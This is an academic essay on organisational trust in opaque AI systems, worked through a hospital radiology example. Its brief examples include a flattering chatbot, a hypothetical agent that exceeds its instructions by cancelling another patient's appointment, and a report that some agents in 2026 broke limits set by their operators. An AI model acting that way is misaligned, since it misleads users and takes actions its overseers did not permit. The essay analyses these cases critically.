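# Trust in opaque AI systems as an organisational problem

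## What organisational researchers mean by trust

Researchers on organisational trust study why people at work choose to depend on colleagues, superiors and other firms whose conduct they cannot fully supervise. Psychologists, sociologists and management scholars have studied this question since at least the 1950s, almost always in relation to people or human organisations. Many organisations now also act on the output of artificial intelligence (AI) models whose reasoning none of their staff can follow. Such a model is called a black box because its users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. A system is opaque to a particular person if that person cannot learn why it produced a given output.

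In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital's radiology department buys a diagnostic model that marks chest X-rays as suspicious or clear. The doctor depends on the marks to decide which scans to read first and how long to look at them. The manager who signed the contract depends on the doctors to notice when a mark is wrong, and on the company that built the model (the supplier) to have tested it honestly and to report faults. The supplier depends on the hospital (the deployer) to use the model on the kind of patient it was built for. The regulator that allowed the product onto the market depends on the supplier's documents for much of its knowledge. The patient depends on all of them and has probably met only the doctor. Saying that "the hospital trusts its AI" treats these half a dozen relationships as one.

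### The model of 1995

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. To be vulnerable means to have something to lose. The trustor (the party that trusts) expects the trustee (the party that is trusted) to do something important to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee. The model is still in use, and is one of five that *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had in mind a trustee that appears to act of its own volition, so it is an open question whether the model fits software, although *Ties of Trust* (2025) records that researchers have applied it to recommender systems and computer vision.

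The model is a sequence that begins with the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable trait that varies with personality, upbringing and culture. Propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee. A manager who readily trusts people will trust an unknown supplier more than a wary colleague would.

As the trustor learns more about the trustee, they form a view of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee whom one would trust with technical analysis but not with a first approach to an important customer. Similarly, a supplier may be excellent at chest X-rays and have nothing useful to offer on mammograms. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee seems to want to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive, as when a mentor helps a junior colleague without reward.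 Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because a firm could consistently pursue profit at all costs, and a customer who rejects that principle would not credit the firm with integrity.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and a lack of any one of them can undo trust. If an employee confesses mistakes to a mentor who is able and upright but has no attachment to her, the mentor may use the confession to serve the company at her expense. A kind mentor without ability may damage her career by talking to the wrong people. Mayer and colleagues left open how low one quality can sink before trust fails. As a difficult case, they describe a capable manager of doubtful integrity who favours one employee, even at the expense of others. The employee has reason to expect further favours, but also to wonder when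 the manager will act at her expense too. Her general propensity to trust may determine whether she trusts the manager.

The authors expected integrity to count most at the start of a relationship, since a trustor can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to gain influence as the two sides deal with each other directly. A hospital with a new supplier can call the company's other customers, but it has no experience yet of how the company treats the hospital itself when something goes wrong.

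Trust is only a willingness, so up to this point nobody has risked anything. The trustor now weighs trust against perceived risk, meaning the likely gains and losses apart from anything to do with this trustee. The trustor acts if trust is greater than perceived risk and holds back if the risk is greater. The article gives no common scale for the two, so this comparison describes the decision but can't be used to calculate it. The act is called "risk taking in relationship". The manager might let scans that the model marks as clear go without a second reading in routine screening but not in the emergency department, even though her trust in the supplier is the same.

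The outcome then affects how much the manager trusts the supplier in future. If the model misses a tumour, she revises her view of the supplier's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on how she explains the miss. She may conclude that the company lacked the skill to prevent it, or that it knew of the fault and kept quiet.

Mayer and colleagues presented their 1995 model as propositions for others to test. In a 2007 meta-analysis of later studies, Colquitt, Scott and LePine found that ability, benevolence and integrity each had a separate effect on trust, and that trust predicted risk-taking. Trust remains difficult to measure. Mayer and colleagues had already identified it as the most problematic component of the model, because a questionnaire has to capture willingness to be vulnerable separately from beliefs about the trustee and from what the respondent then does.

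### A second definition

Three years later, Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and colleagues (1998), in *Not so different after all*, looked for an understanding of trust that several disciplines could share. Economists tended to treat trust as calculation or as a product of institutions, psychologists in terms of personal attributes, and sociologists in terms of social relationships. The resulting definition describes trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability" based on positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. Fulmer and Gelfand (2012) quote it beside the older definition in *At What Level (and in Whom) We Trust*. *The Negative Effect of Job Insecurity in the Virtuous Cycle*, an article on employees' trust in their employer, explains that trust in this sense can arise only where there is both risk and interdependence. Risk is the trustor's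 own estimate of the chance of loss, and interdependence means that one party cannot get what it needs without the other.

Both definitions centre on vulnerability, but the 1998 wording is looser. It omits the clause about monitoring and control, and the expectation can concern behaviour regardless of the intentions behind it.

Fulmer and Gelfand collected 375 papers from twenty journals, covering the years 2000 to 2011. Most of the definitions they found included both positive expectations and willingness to accept vulnerability, but many mentioned only the expectations. A survey that asks doctors whether they expect the model to be accurate measures only expectation. A doctor who expects accuracy may still refuse to act on the model's mark without looking for herself.

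### Neighbouring ideas

Trustworthiness is a quality of the trustee, whereas trust is something the trustor does. The two can differ, as when many investors trust a swindler. *Trust Profiles*, a study of trust and work engagement, warns that researchers sometimes measure one and report the other.

Cooperation can occur without trust. Mayer and colleagues described an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts. The employee sees no risk because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, but to an outsider the two appear to trust each other.

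Organisational researchers distinguish trust from confidence, a distinction they borrowed from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In his example, people who leave the house every morning without a weapon, and never consider carrying one, are showing confidence. Trust requires a person to recognise that the other party might disappoint them and to go ahead anyway. A patient who does not know that a model sorted her X-ray is therefore not trusting the model, even if she waits calmly for the result.

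Predictability is also not enough for trust. A superior who always punishes staff for bringing bad news is predictable, and that is why they will not risk bringing him any.

Control is the hardest concept to distinguish from trust, because it can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an online marketplace promises every dissatisfied buyer an immediate refund, and sales between strangers rise. Buyers can now deal with sellers they do not trust, because the operator has taken over the loss. The operator may nevertheless mistake the rise in sales for evidence that buyers have come to trust the sellers.

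### Control, and the levels at which trust operates

In a 2007 review of their model, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis treated trust and control as alternative means of managing risk. Where perceived risk exceeds trust, an organisation can use controls to lower the risk to a level the existing trust can cover. For example, a manager who leaves a deputy in charge for a week may not ring the office at all, or may ring every second day or at every opportunity. The calls are a control, and their frequency roughly indicates how far the perceived risk exceeds the manager's trust in the deputy.

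Mayer and colleagues had already pointed out in 1995 that under a strict control system, people may attribute a trustee's good conduct to the system and learn nothing about the trustee. They also cited the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who in 1970 described a spiral in which an employee takes constant surveillance as a sign of distrust and cheats when the chance arises, and the supervisor, expecting this, keeps watching. A second reading of every scan marked as clear may still be right for the radiology department's patients. But with that check in place, the department's use of the model is poor evidence that anybody there trusts the supplier.

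The 2007 review also covered trust at the level of groups and whole organisations. Fulmer and Gelfand drew a useful distinction between the level of trust, meaning who holds it, and its referent, meaning the party trusted. One radiologist's trust in the supplier is trust at the individual level with an organisation as its referent. The department's trust in the same supplier is at team level, and it exists only if there is sufficient consensus among the members. If half the doctors accept the company's assurances and half dismiss them, the team has no shared trust, even though a survey would still yield an average.

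Dirks, Kong and Gillespie (2025), in *Human Resource Practices and Employee Trust*, reviewed studies of personnel practices and found that these practices relate differently to trust in four referents (the parties being trusted), with different outcomes in turn. Fulmer and Gelfand noticed that nearly all definitions of trust between organisations explicitly mention risk and opportunism, while definitions of trust between colleagues do so less consistently. A hospital buying from a company is in the more guarded kind of relationship, between organisations.

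The meaning of trust also changes when the trustee is an organisation rather than a person. *Trust in the Leader and Trust in the Organization in Healthcare*, a research review, collected eleven definitions of trust in a leader and sorted them into emotional and cognitive ones. The twelve definitions of trust in an organisation needed a further category, the predictability of the organisation's functions. Predictability, which Mayer and colleagues had judged insufficient for trust between two people, therefore becomes part of the definition when the trustee is an institution. Trust in a wholly impersonal arrangement, such as a certification scheme, is even further from trust in a person, and sociologists call it system trust.

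### Whose interests trust serves

Critics from industrial relations have a more basic complaint, that most research on trust within organisations assumes managers and employees want the same things. Siebert, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Looking ‘beyond the factory gates’*, read 130 works on trust between employees and their organisations and classified them with a scheme from the British sociologist Alan Fox. In the view Fox called unitarist, managers and employees share one purpose, and conflict is a malfunction. Pluralists hold that the groups in a firm have separate and legitimate interests, which they must settle by bargaining. In the radical view, conflict stems from unequal power in society, so employees never enter the employment contract as equals. Siebert and colleagues classed the large majority of the works as unitarist and named the 1995 article as a strong example.

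They object that such research serves management's agenda and ignores who gains when employees trust. They cite work by Skinner, Dietz and Weibel on trust as a "poisoned chalice", for instance where managers "trust" under-skilled workers with tasks beyond their capability to load more work on them. Similarly, a manager in the hospital may speak of trust in the model when she means that doctors should get through more scans in an hour, and a doctor who hesitates to rely on it may be protecting her patients or her licence. Researchers who record the doctor's reluctance as a lack of trust have adopted the manager's standpoint without arguing for it.

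There are replies to this criticism, some of them in the critics' own paper. The critics chose 57 of the 130 works from their own knowledge and the advice of other trust scholars rather than by citation count, and they concede that their classification is subjective. They class the 2007 review by Schoorman, Mayer and Davis as pluralist because it considers unequal power. They also use the 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. That definition does not assume that trust is good. Under the 1995 model, an employee who considers management able but indifferent to her has a reason to withhold trust.

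The model cannot explain why whole categories of employees end up with that opinion, and Mayer and colleagues had expressly left trust in social systems outside its scope. Fox's explanation was that employers show little commitment to employees in narrow, closely controlled jobs, who then have little reason to trust in return. In *Toward a contemporary understanding of organizational trust in socio-economic systems*, van Rietschoten and van Bommel found two interpretations of trust in 160 papers from thirty years of research. One was a "utilitarian" reading concerned with the benefits that trust brings, which partly supports the critics. The objection is therefore stronger against how researchers have used the model than against the model itself, and it applies fully wherever an employer tries to raise its staff's trust in a tool that the employer chose.

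### Learned models, language models and agents

A programmed rule is an instruction written by a person, such as to flag every patient with a temperature above 38 degrees. Anyone who can read the program can see why it flagged a patient. To make a learned model, developers instead collect examples, such as many thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs closely match the diagnoses. Nobody writes down what a tumour looks like. An engineer can print out the finished numbers and still learn almost nothing about why the model marked one scan as suspicious, although a radiology department can count how often the model is right.

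A language model is a learned model that developers train on very large quantities of text to predict the next fragment, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. The hospital might use one to summarise patient records or draft letters. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and most current agents are built around a language model. The model produces a command, ordinary software executes it, the result goes back into the model as input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. In the radiology department, an agent could fetch a patient's earlier scans, compare them with the new one, draft the report and book the follow-up appointment, and the doctor might see only the draft.

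## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

The doctor who receives the agent's draft may say that she trusts it. Several philosophers think she only relies on it, as she relies on a lift, and that she can trust only people and perhaps organisations. This dispute is partly about vocabulary, but it also concerns accountability, because people who feel betrayed look for somebody to answer for it, which software cannot do.

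### The sceptical argument

One argument holds that people can rely on software but that any trust they place in it is misplaced. Trust, on this view, requires the trusted party to have motives or commitments towards whoever trusts it, and software has neither.

The first premise goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who separated trust from reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Someone who trusts depends on another's goodwill and can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. *Before and beyond trust*, an article on medical AI, also draws on Baier's point that nobody can trust on request. The words "trust me"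 at best reassure a person who already trusts. The article's example is care.data, an English scheme for sharing patient records, where asking a doubtful public for trust was counterproductive.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction to AI by comparing three philosophical accounts of trust. All three require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions. The rational account requires nothing more, because it treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour. The affective account adds that the trustee must have goodwill, meaning that they are moved by the thought that somebody is counting on them. The normative account requires the trustee to have a commitment to the trustor and to be the kind of being that people can fairly blame for breaking it.

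Ryan rejects the rational account of trust, using an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. The women can predict his behaviour and may call him reliable, but if they know his reasons, he cannot betray them, because they never trusted him. Organisational researchers should find this easy to accept, since Mayer and colleagues also held that predictability is not enough for trust.

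Ryan supports the second premise by arguing that nothing matters to an AI system. Developers may give it something like motives, but it cannot bear responsibility and feels nothing towards the person who depends on it. He discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's example of a robot chauffeur. The passenger orders it to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to a hospital, but the robot refuses and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani said he would feel let down, but conceded that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

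Parts of Ryan's argument are dated. He describes a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed, which fits written rules better than learned models. He also confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and a language model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions does not fit that description well. Neither point is enough to support the opposing view. The second premise requires only that a system cannot care or answer for its conduct, and a wider range of tasks does not by itself refute that.

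Ryan worries most about responsibility. In 2019 the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI said that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as its designers and the organisations using it. He argues that speaking this way could let a car maker blame a crash on the car's own decisions. He does not recommend distrusting AI, and he accepts that we can trust the people and companies behind it. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms and trust the company to deal with fraud. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it.

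### Replies from organisational research

The 1995 definition refers only to a "party", and its wording doesn't require that party to have feelings. Its creators explained in 1996 that they had designed the model to hold at every level, from individuals to whole organisations, as Singh and Mayer recall in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. This is weak support for the idea that software can be trusted, because departments and companies are made up of people.

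A second reply is that people say they trust machines, and act accordingly. Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022), in *Why do users trust algorithms?*, recount how information systems researchers moved away from the position that "people trust people, not technology", partly because of evidence that people respond to a machine's social cues as though they were dealing with a person. Ryan answers that sincere trust can still be misplaced, as when patients trust a surgeon who forged his qualifications.

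What people do with a system is even weaker evidence of trust than what they say about it. Singh and Mayer criticise Kaplan and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 articles for defining trust as a kind of reliance, because people also rely on things when they have no alternative. A junior doctor alone on a night shift may follow the model's mark while thinking poorly of the model. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* found that experimenters often do not build a definition of trust into their protocols, and warned that this can lead to overclaimed findings. Researchers who report "trust" because participants followed a model's advice may have measured something else.

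The third reply is to change the factors. In 2011 McKnight and colleagues proposed judging a technology by its functionality (whether it has the features the task needs), its reliability (whether it works consistently) and its helpfulness (whether it gives the user adequate help). These roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence. Cabiddu and colleagues, who report this work, follow Lankton and colleagues (2015) in calling the newer set system-like and the older set human-like. Which set fits better depends on how human the technology seems to its users. With the system-like factors, a doctor doesn't have to judge whether her scanner is benevolent. But these factors also leave out the goodwill that Baier thought essential to trust, so a sceptic can accept all three and call the result reliance.

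Much of the disagreement comes from using "trust" and "reliance" to draw two different distinctions. Baier and Ryan distinguish trust from reliance by the trustee's motives. Organisational researchers treat trust as a state of mind and reliance as behaviour. A manager may be willing to let a model clear scans unsupervised but never do so, or she may do so unwillingly because a contract obliges her. This second distinction applies to software as well as to people, which gives researchers a reason to keep the word "trust" when they study AI, provided that they do not treat a user's willingness as evidence that the machine cares about the user.

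Philosophers have also looked for a middle position. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describe Tavani's four levels of trust, in which trusting a thermostat means expecting it to behave predictably and only a conscious agent could receive full human trust. Zanotti and colleagues propose a separate notion of trust in AI that requires reliability, fairness, transparency, privacy and similar qualities, but not goodwill. Song and colleagues object that several of these qualities, including accountability, are presumably achievements of the people around the system. They also object that the sceptics' view would make justified trust in AI unattainable in fields such as medicine, where trust is essential. That consequence is unwelcome, but it does not show that the sceptics are wrong, and patients could still trust the doctors and the hospital.

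### Three systems, three qualities

The answer may also depend on the system. The radiology department's scan classifier does one thing. But a chatbot can flatter its user by agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, and an agent told to draft a report and book a follow-up might go beyond its instructions and cancel another patient's appointment to free the slot.

Ability is the easiest of the three qualities to apply to an AI system. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, find that it translates reasonably well into functionality and reliability, whereas benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily" with software. A department can assess the classifier's ability by counting missed tumours and false alarms. The chatbot's ability is harder to judge. Evans, Akrong and Wensley, in *Perceived Factors of Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial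 Intelligence (GenAI)*, point out that such systems fit their answers to the wording and tone of the prompt, so users can bias the answer towards what they already expect. A manager who asks why second readings are wasteful and receives a fluent case against them has learned little about the chatbot's competence in radiology. But the exchange feels like a successful test, and she can quickly repeat it many times.

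The agent can be able without being trustworthy. Singh and Mayer argue that when people think a system works against them, they consider it less trustworthy the more able it is. The agent could cancel appointments only because it was able to operate the booking system.

Benevolence barely applies to the classifier, which produces a mark and has no dealings with anyone. A question about whether it means well can only be about the supplier or the hospital. The chatbot is more misleading because its output resembles benevolence. A benevolent mentor will sometimes tell a junior colleague that her plan is bad, so constant agreement is not benevolent even when judged by conduct alone. A user who takes warm phrasing for concern is therefore wrong about both what the system is and what it does for her.

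A further problem is whose good is at stake. The agent cancelled one patient's appointment to make room for another's, which served the patient named in its task and harmed the other. Singh and Mayer adopt a definition of benevolence from research on trust in government, in which the trustor asks whether the trustee cares about "people like me". A patient could at least ask this of a hospital that lets an agent manage its bookings.

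Integrity requires principles, and the classifier has none. It may still be consistent, which is why reliability is used in place of integrity for systems. The flattering chatbot lacks even that consistency. If it tells the manager that second readings are wasteful and an hour later tells a worried doctor that they are indispensable, no principle about radiology fits both answers.

Agents make integrity a meaningful question again, in a limited sense. The hospital gives the agent a rule that it is technically able to break, and breaking it may complete the task sooner. Observers can then ask whether the agent keeps the rule when it is inconvenient and nobody is watching, which is close to what an employer wants to know about a new member of staff. In 2026 some agents exceeded the limits their operators had set. If an agent breaks a rule because it misread it, clearer instructions might fix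 the problem, but an agent that represents the rule correctly and still breaks it needs narrower access.

Simion and Kelp, whose work Song and colleagues discuss, hold that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that an artefact's obligations come from its function, which depends on what its designer intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. On this view, a classifier can have obligations without having goodwill, and it falls short of one when it misses tumours. The philosopher J. Adam Carter doubts that a thing without consciousness or intentions can have obligations. Simion and Kelp's view also implies, awkwardly, that a flattering chatbot does what it is for if its designer intended it to keep users pleased.

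The other complication is that good people sometimes break rules. Song and colleagues cite the Confucian virtue of *xin* (usually translated as trustworthiness), under which a person must judge whether keeping a promise is still right. Someone who promised to help a friend, and then learns that the friend has committed murder, should withhold the help. By this standard, an agent that never exceeded its instructions would still lack integrity, because it would only be obeying. Few hospitals would want their booking agent to exercise such judgement. They can reasonably ask it to stay within its limits, which is a lesser quality than integrity, and if it fails, the blame falls on whoever built it or gave it access.

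### Judging the system together with its organisation

Singh, a computer scientist, and Mayer, the first author of the 1995 model, would not ask these questions about the software alone. They reject the purely technical view of AI because it leaves little room for benevolence or integrity. They also reject, for this purpose, ascribing a mind to the machine, as when people say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold. This can be a convenient shorthand, but it hides the people and organisations that shape what the machine does.

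They judge the AI implementation, meaning the technology as a particular organisation uses it. Its ability is how well it serves the organisation's purpose. Its benevolence depends on how far the technology and the organisation together take account of the interests of those affected, and its integrity depends on how far they respect social and legal norms. The same classifier could therefore deserve different judgements in two hospitals if one uses it to decide which scans doctors read first and the other uses it to cut the number of doctors.

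To make the judgement practical, Singh and Mayer cross the three qualities with four concerns of the US National Science Foundation: fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The foundation had left these concerns undefined, so Singh and Mayer supplied working definitions. Each of the twelve combinations has one or more questions about a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. Under integrity and accountability, for instance, the bank's customers would ask whether the reasons given for a refusal are truthful. The grid separates judgements that a single trust score would merge. If the system favours married applicants, a married couple who oppose such discrimination may find it benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity.

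The proposal avoids much of the sceptical argument, since an organisation contains people who can have commitments and take blame. But many of the questions are still about what "the AI" does, as if the software could be honest by itself. Singh and Mayer also suggest adding up the answers across rows or columns, which would let high ability make up for poor integrity, although in the 1995 model lacking one quality can undo trust. Song and colleagues handle this better. They treat a trustworthy system as a network of technology, developers, professionals and legal institutions, rank the qualities by priority, and set a minimum for each. Both proposals are conceptual, and neither paper tests whether organisations that score well deserve more trust in practice.

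### What the empirical studies found

Glikson and Woolley (2020), in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 150 empirical studies from roughly two decades. They separated cognitive trust, based on a judgement of competence and dependability, from emotional trust, based on feelings such as liking or comfort. Cognitive trust varied with how reliable and transparent the system was, whether it had a physical presence, and whether its behaviour conveyed social closeness. Human-like features mattered particularly for emotional trust. A friendly voice may therefore make staff more comfortable with a system without giving them more reason to think it accurate.

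The form of the AI also affected how trust changed with use. As Cabiddu and colleagues summarise the findings, cognitive trust in robots started low and grew with experience. Trust in virtual agents such as chatbots, and in AI embedded invisibly in other software, started high and fell once users discovered that the machine was less intelligent than they had expected. The radiology department's classifier is embedded, so a survey in its first week might record more trust than one six months later. The finding on chatbots should be applied cautiously to current ones, because the review predates today's language models and the disappointed users had met much weaker systems.

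Glikson and Woolley acknowledged that researchers had measured trust in many different ways, and that most of the evidence came from short experiments with small samples. Trust probably develops differently over years of work in which mistakes have consequences. A student who accepts a robot's advice for half an hour in a laboratory has little to lose, and so hardly meets the 1995 definition of trust, which requires vulnerability.

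In a review of 72 articles, Cabiddu and colleagues considered how trust changes over time. Besides human-like and system-like characteristics, they identified the user's propensity to trust, social influence, familiarity and the usual drivers of technology acceptance, such as ease of use. They proposed that initial trust and later trust depend on different factors, and that the change from one to the other is related to whether users see the technology as human-like or system-like. This would explain why neither the human-like nor the system-like factors have displaced the other, but it is a framework built from earlier studies, most of which looked at a single encounter.

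Research on trust in AI has grown faster than its theory. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) counted 157 Google Scholar results for "trust in AI" up to 2017 and 7,310 from 2021 to 2023. It criticised the lack of theory fitted to particular contexts and the heavy use of exploratory methods. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* found the literature fragmented and noted how little researchers knew about the vulnerabilities of different groups. This gap is serious for a definition of trust based on vulnerability, because a classifier that misses a tumour puts the patient's life and the doctor's reputation at risk.

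The largest recent synthesis is Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*. Yu pooled 592 effect sizes (standardised measures of how strongly two things go together) from 120 independent studies in 104 articles, compared with 65 articles in the meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues. Yu also examined whether the relationships changed with the way researchers measured trust, the AI's physical form, and the design and setting of the study. These checks address the weaknesses that Glikson and Woolley had admitted, although pooling short experiments does not provide long-term evidence. Yu still lists as an open question whether ability, benevolence and integrity apply to AI at all. More correlations will not settle that on their own, because respondents can rate a program's benevolence whether or not it has any.

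## What opacity hides and whether trust requires an explanation

People who judge a colleague's benevolence usually have some idea of why the colleague acts as he does. They often have no such idea about a learned model, and some philosophers think this rules out trust altogether. Whether those philosophers are right depends on what is opaque about the model and to whom.

### Opaque to whom

Opacity is a relation between a system and a person, so the same system can be opaque to one member of staff and clear to another. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, likewise define a process as transparent to someone if its features make it practical for that person, given their likely training and resources, to know the elements that matter for their purposes. The definition refers to purposes because nobody needs to know everything. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid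 of black box algorithms?*, mention a program that displays blood results. A doctor loses nothing by not knowing the internal format in which the program stores each value.

Both papers build on Jenna Burrell's 2016 distinction between three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Other systems are open to inspection, but the people inspecting them lack the technical skill to understand them. Even experts with full access may be unable to understand a learned model, because its calculations involve a huge number of variables at once and do not follow the steps of human reasoning. Durán and Jongsma illustrate this last difficulty with a program stopped midway. No person or team could explain its state at that moment, reconstruct how it got there or predict what it would do next, because people remember too little and calculate too slowly.

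A supplier can end secrecy by disclosing what it knows, and a hospital can make up for missing skill by training staff or hiring a specialist. Neither step does much to reduce the opacity caused by a system's complexity.

People can also lack two different kinds of knowledge about a model. A doctor may not be able to find out why it marked a particular scan as suspicious. Or she may be unable to judge the tool as a whole, because she does not know which scans the supplier trained it on, how it was validated (tested on cases it had not seen before), or how often it misses tumours and raises false alarms. A hospital may have excellent error statistics for a model even though nobody can explain any of its marks. A score that adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure is easy to follow, but its supplier may never have checked whether it predicts anything.

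The doctor in the radiology department mostly has difficulty with individual marks. The difficulty comes from complexity, so publishing the program code or sending her on a course would not help much. An accurate explanation of the mark might help, and so might reading the scan herself before she sees the mark. Researchers have observed this order of reading in hospitals.

The manager has to judge the tool as a whole, so explanations of individual marks would be of little use to her. She faces the problem of secrecy if the supplier treats its training data as a trade secret, and the problem of lack of skill if she cannot tell a good validation study from a poor one. She can require disclosure in the contract, pay a statistician to read the studies, and have the department run the model on its own past scans with known outcomes.

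The supplier's engineers can see the data, the code and every number in the model, so only its complexity limits their understanding of it. They may know very little about how the hospital uses the product, and need reports from its staff to find out. The regulator can demand documents that a customer cannot, but needs people who can check them. The patient is in the worst position, because the model is kept secret from her and is also too technical and too complex for her to understand. She can reasonably ask to be told when a model was involved. Durán and Jongsma add that her doctor should be able to explain what the suggested treatments would mean for her, and that this matters more than explaining the algorithm.

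If the hospital asks only for "transparency", the supplier can give the doctor coloured pictures and withhold the validation data the manager needs.

### The argument for distrust

According to the philosophical case for distrusting opaque systems, trust in serious matters such as health, liberty and money depends on how and why the trusted party acts, as well as on whether the job gets done. Suppose a client committed to fighting climate change hands her savings to a broker who knows her views. He invests the money in coal and oil and earns her a good return. She may still feel betrayed, even though he was competent.

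The next premise is that the trustor needs some insight into the trustee's reasons, because otherwise she has no grounds for thinking that those reasons take account of her interests. She does not need to know how the trustee works internally. A patient wants to hear why her doctor recommends this operation for her, but she does not need to examine the doctor's brain or study pathology.

The last premise is that deep learning hides how and why a system reaches its results. Deep learning trains models that pass information through many layers of calculation, including most modern image classifiers and language models. In medicine, for example, researchers trained a model called Deep Patient on the records of about 700,000 patients. It predicted several diseases, including schizophrenia and some cancers, better than simpler programs did, but the researchers could not tell a patient which factors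 had put her at risk. The conclusion is that such accuracy can justify relying on a system, but trust would lack a basis and distrust is reasonable.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument supports only withholding trust, which is weaker than distrust. Someone with no evidence about another person's motives has reason not to trust him, but no reason yet to think badly of him. The argument is also compatible with using these systems, since a patient can still have good grounds to trust the doctors and organisations around the model.

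### Medicines nobody understood

The premise that reasons matter seems to rule out too much, because medicine has long depended on treatments that worked for unknown reasons. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a commentary on Durán and Jongsma, acknowledges that doctors gave patients aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. Few people would say that those patients should have refused it.

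Véliz and colleagues, however, identify two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on people.

The human origin of algorithms matters more for trust, because algorithms, unlike aspirin, reflect people's choices and the values behind them. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may include a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither the doctor nor the patient can see whether it does. Even a diagnosis may depend on somebody's idea of a normal body. The X-ray classifier marks a scan as suspicious above a set threshold, and whoever chose that threshold decided how many false alarms to accept for each additional tumour found.

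Durán and Jongsma attributed the problem to a lack of choice, which they did not blame on opacity. If the system ranks several suitable treatments and the doctor explains their risks, the patient can choose by her own values even if nobody can understand how the system ranked them. This is a good solution where the system would otherwise show only one treatment. But a ranking can also embody values, and the doctor and patient may never discuss a treatment ranked near the bottom for hidden reasons.

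The premise therefore holds for decisions with values built into them, but is weak for narrow factual tasks. If the supplier discloses the classifier's threshold and how it was chosen, the model's remaining task is to tell tumours from harmless shadows, and the comparison with aspirin is fair. The supplier can disclose both without anyone having to explain the model's inner workings.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

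Trust in human experts challenges the claim that trust requires insight into reasons. Lim and colleagues imagine a nurse who senses that a patient with breathing difficulties is going into cardiac arrest but cannot say why. Experienced doctors often rely on a feel for cases that they could not write down as rules, and their colleagues still trust them. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, maintains that humans are fundamentally opaque to one another and that trust has arguably never required transparency. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who object to holding medical AI to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers.

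The usual reply is that people can question a colleague. A doctor can ask a nurse what she noticed, whether she has seen it before and how sure she is, and even a hesitant answer gives the doctor something to check.

Lim and colleagues call this kind of exchange critical engagement and argue that a transparent model permits a limited form of it. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another. If she can see how the model arrived at its recommendation, she may find that it gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, investigate, and discover a genetic disposition she had overlooked. Or she may find that the model has made a rare mistake.

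When a clinician disagrees with a black box that has a better record than her own, she can keep to her opinion and accept a worse expected result for the patient, or she can give up her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel, whom Lim and colleagues quote, say that such a disagreement is "merely decided in favour of one side". Lim and colleagues claim only that this is one reason to prefer transparent models, and that a hospital has to weigh this reason against any loss of accuracy.

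People can also hold a colleague responsible. Durán and Jongsma note that when doctors make a mistake, others expect them to explain how they reached the diagnosis and to answer for it. Some critics conclude from this that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a diagnosis that came from a black box. Durán and Jongsma disagree, because doctors already use MRI scanners whose inner workings they cannot fully explain, and remain responsible for errors made with them.

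The comparison with scanners is convincing about responsibility for using the device, but less so about explaining errors. An engineer can usually work out why a scanner produced a distorted image, but there may be no one who can work out why a learned model made a mistake.

People trust colleagues who cannot fully explain their reasoning, so trust does not require a complete explanation. But colleagues are only partly opaque to each other. They share training, can ask each other questions, and know that the other person may have to justify a decision later. A doctor can rely on all of this when she trusts a nurse who struggles to explain a judgment, but on none of it when she trusts a classifier.

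### What a proven record can justify

Durán and Jongsma respond to opacity with computational reliabilism, a position Durán and Formanek developed earlier for computer simulations. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They need evidence that the process is reliable, but they do not have to know how it works.

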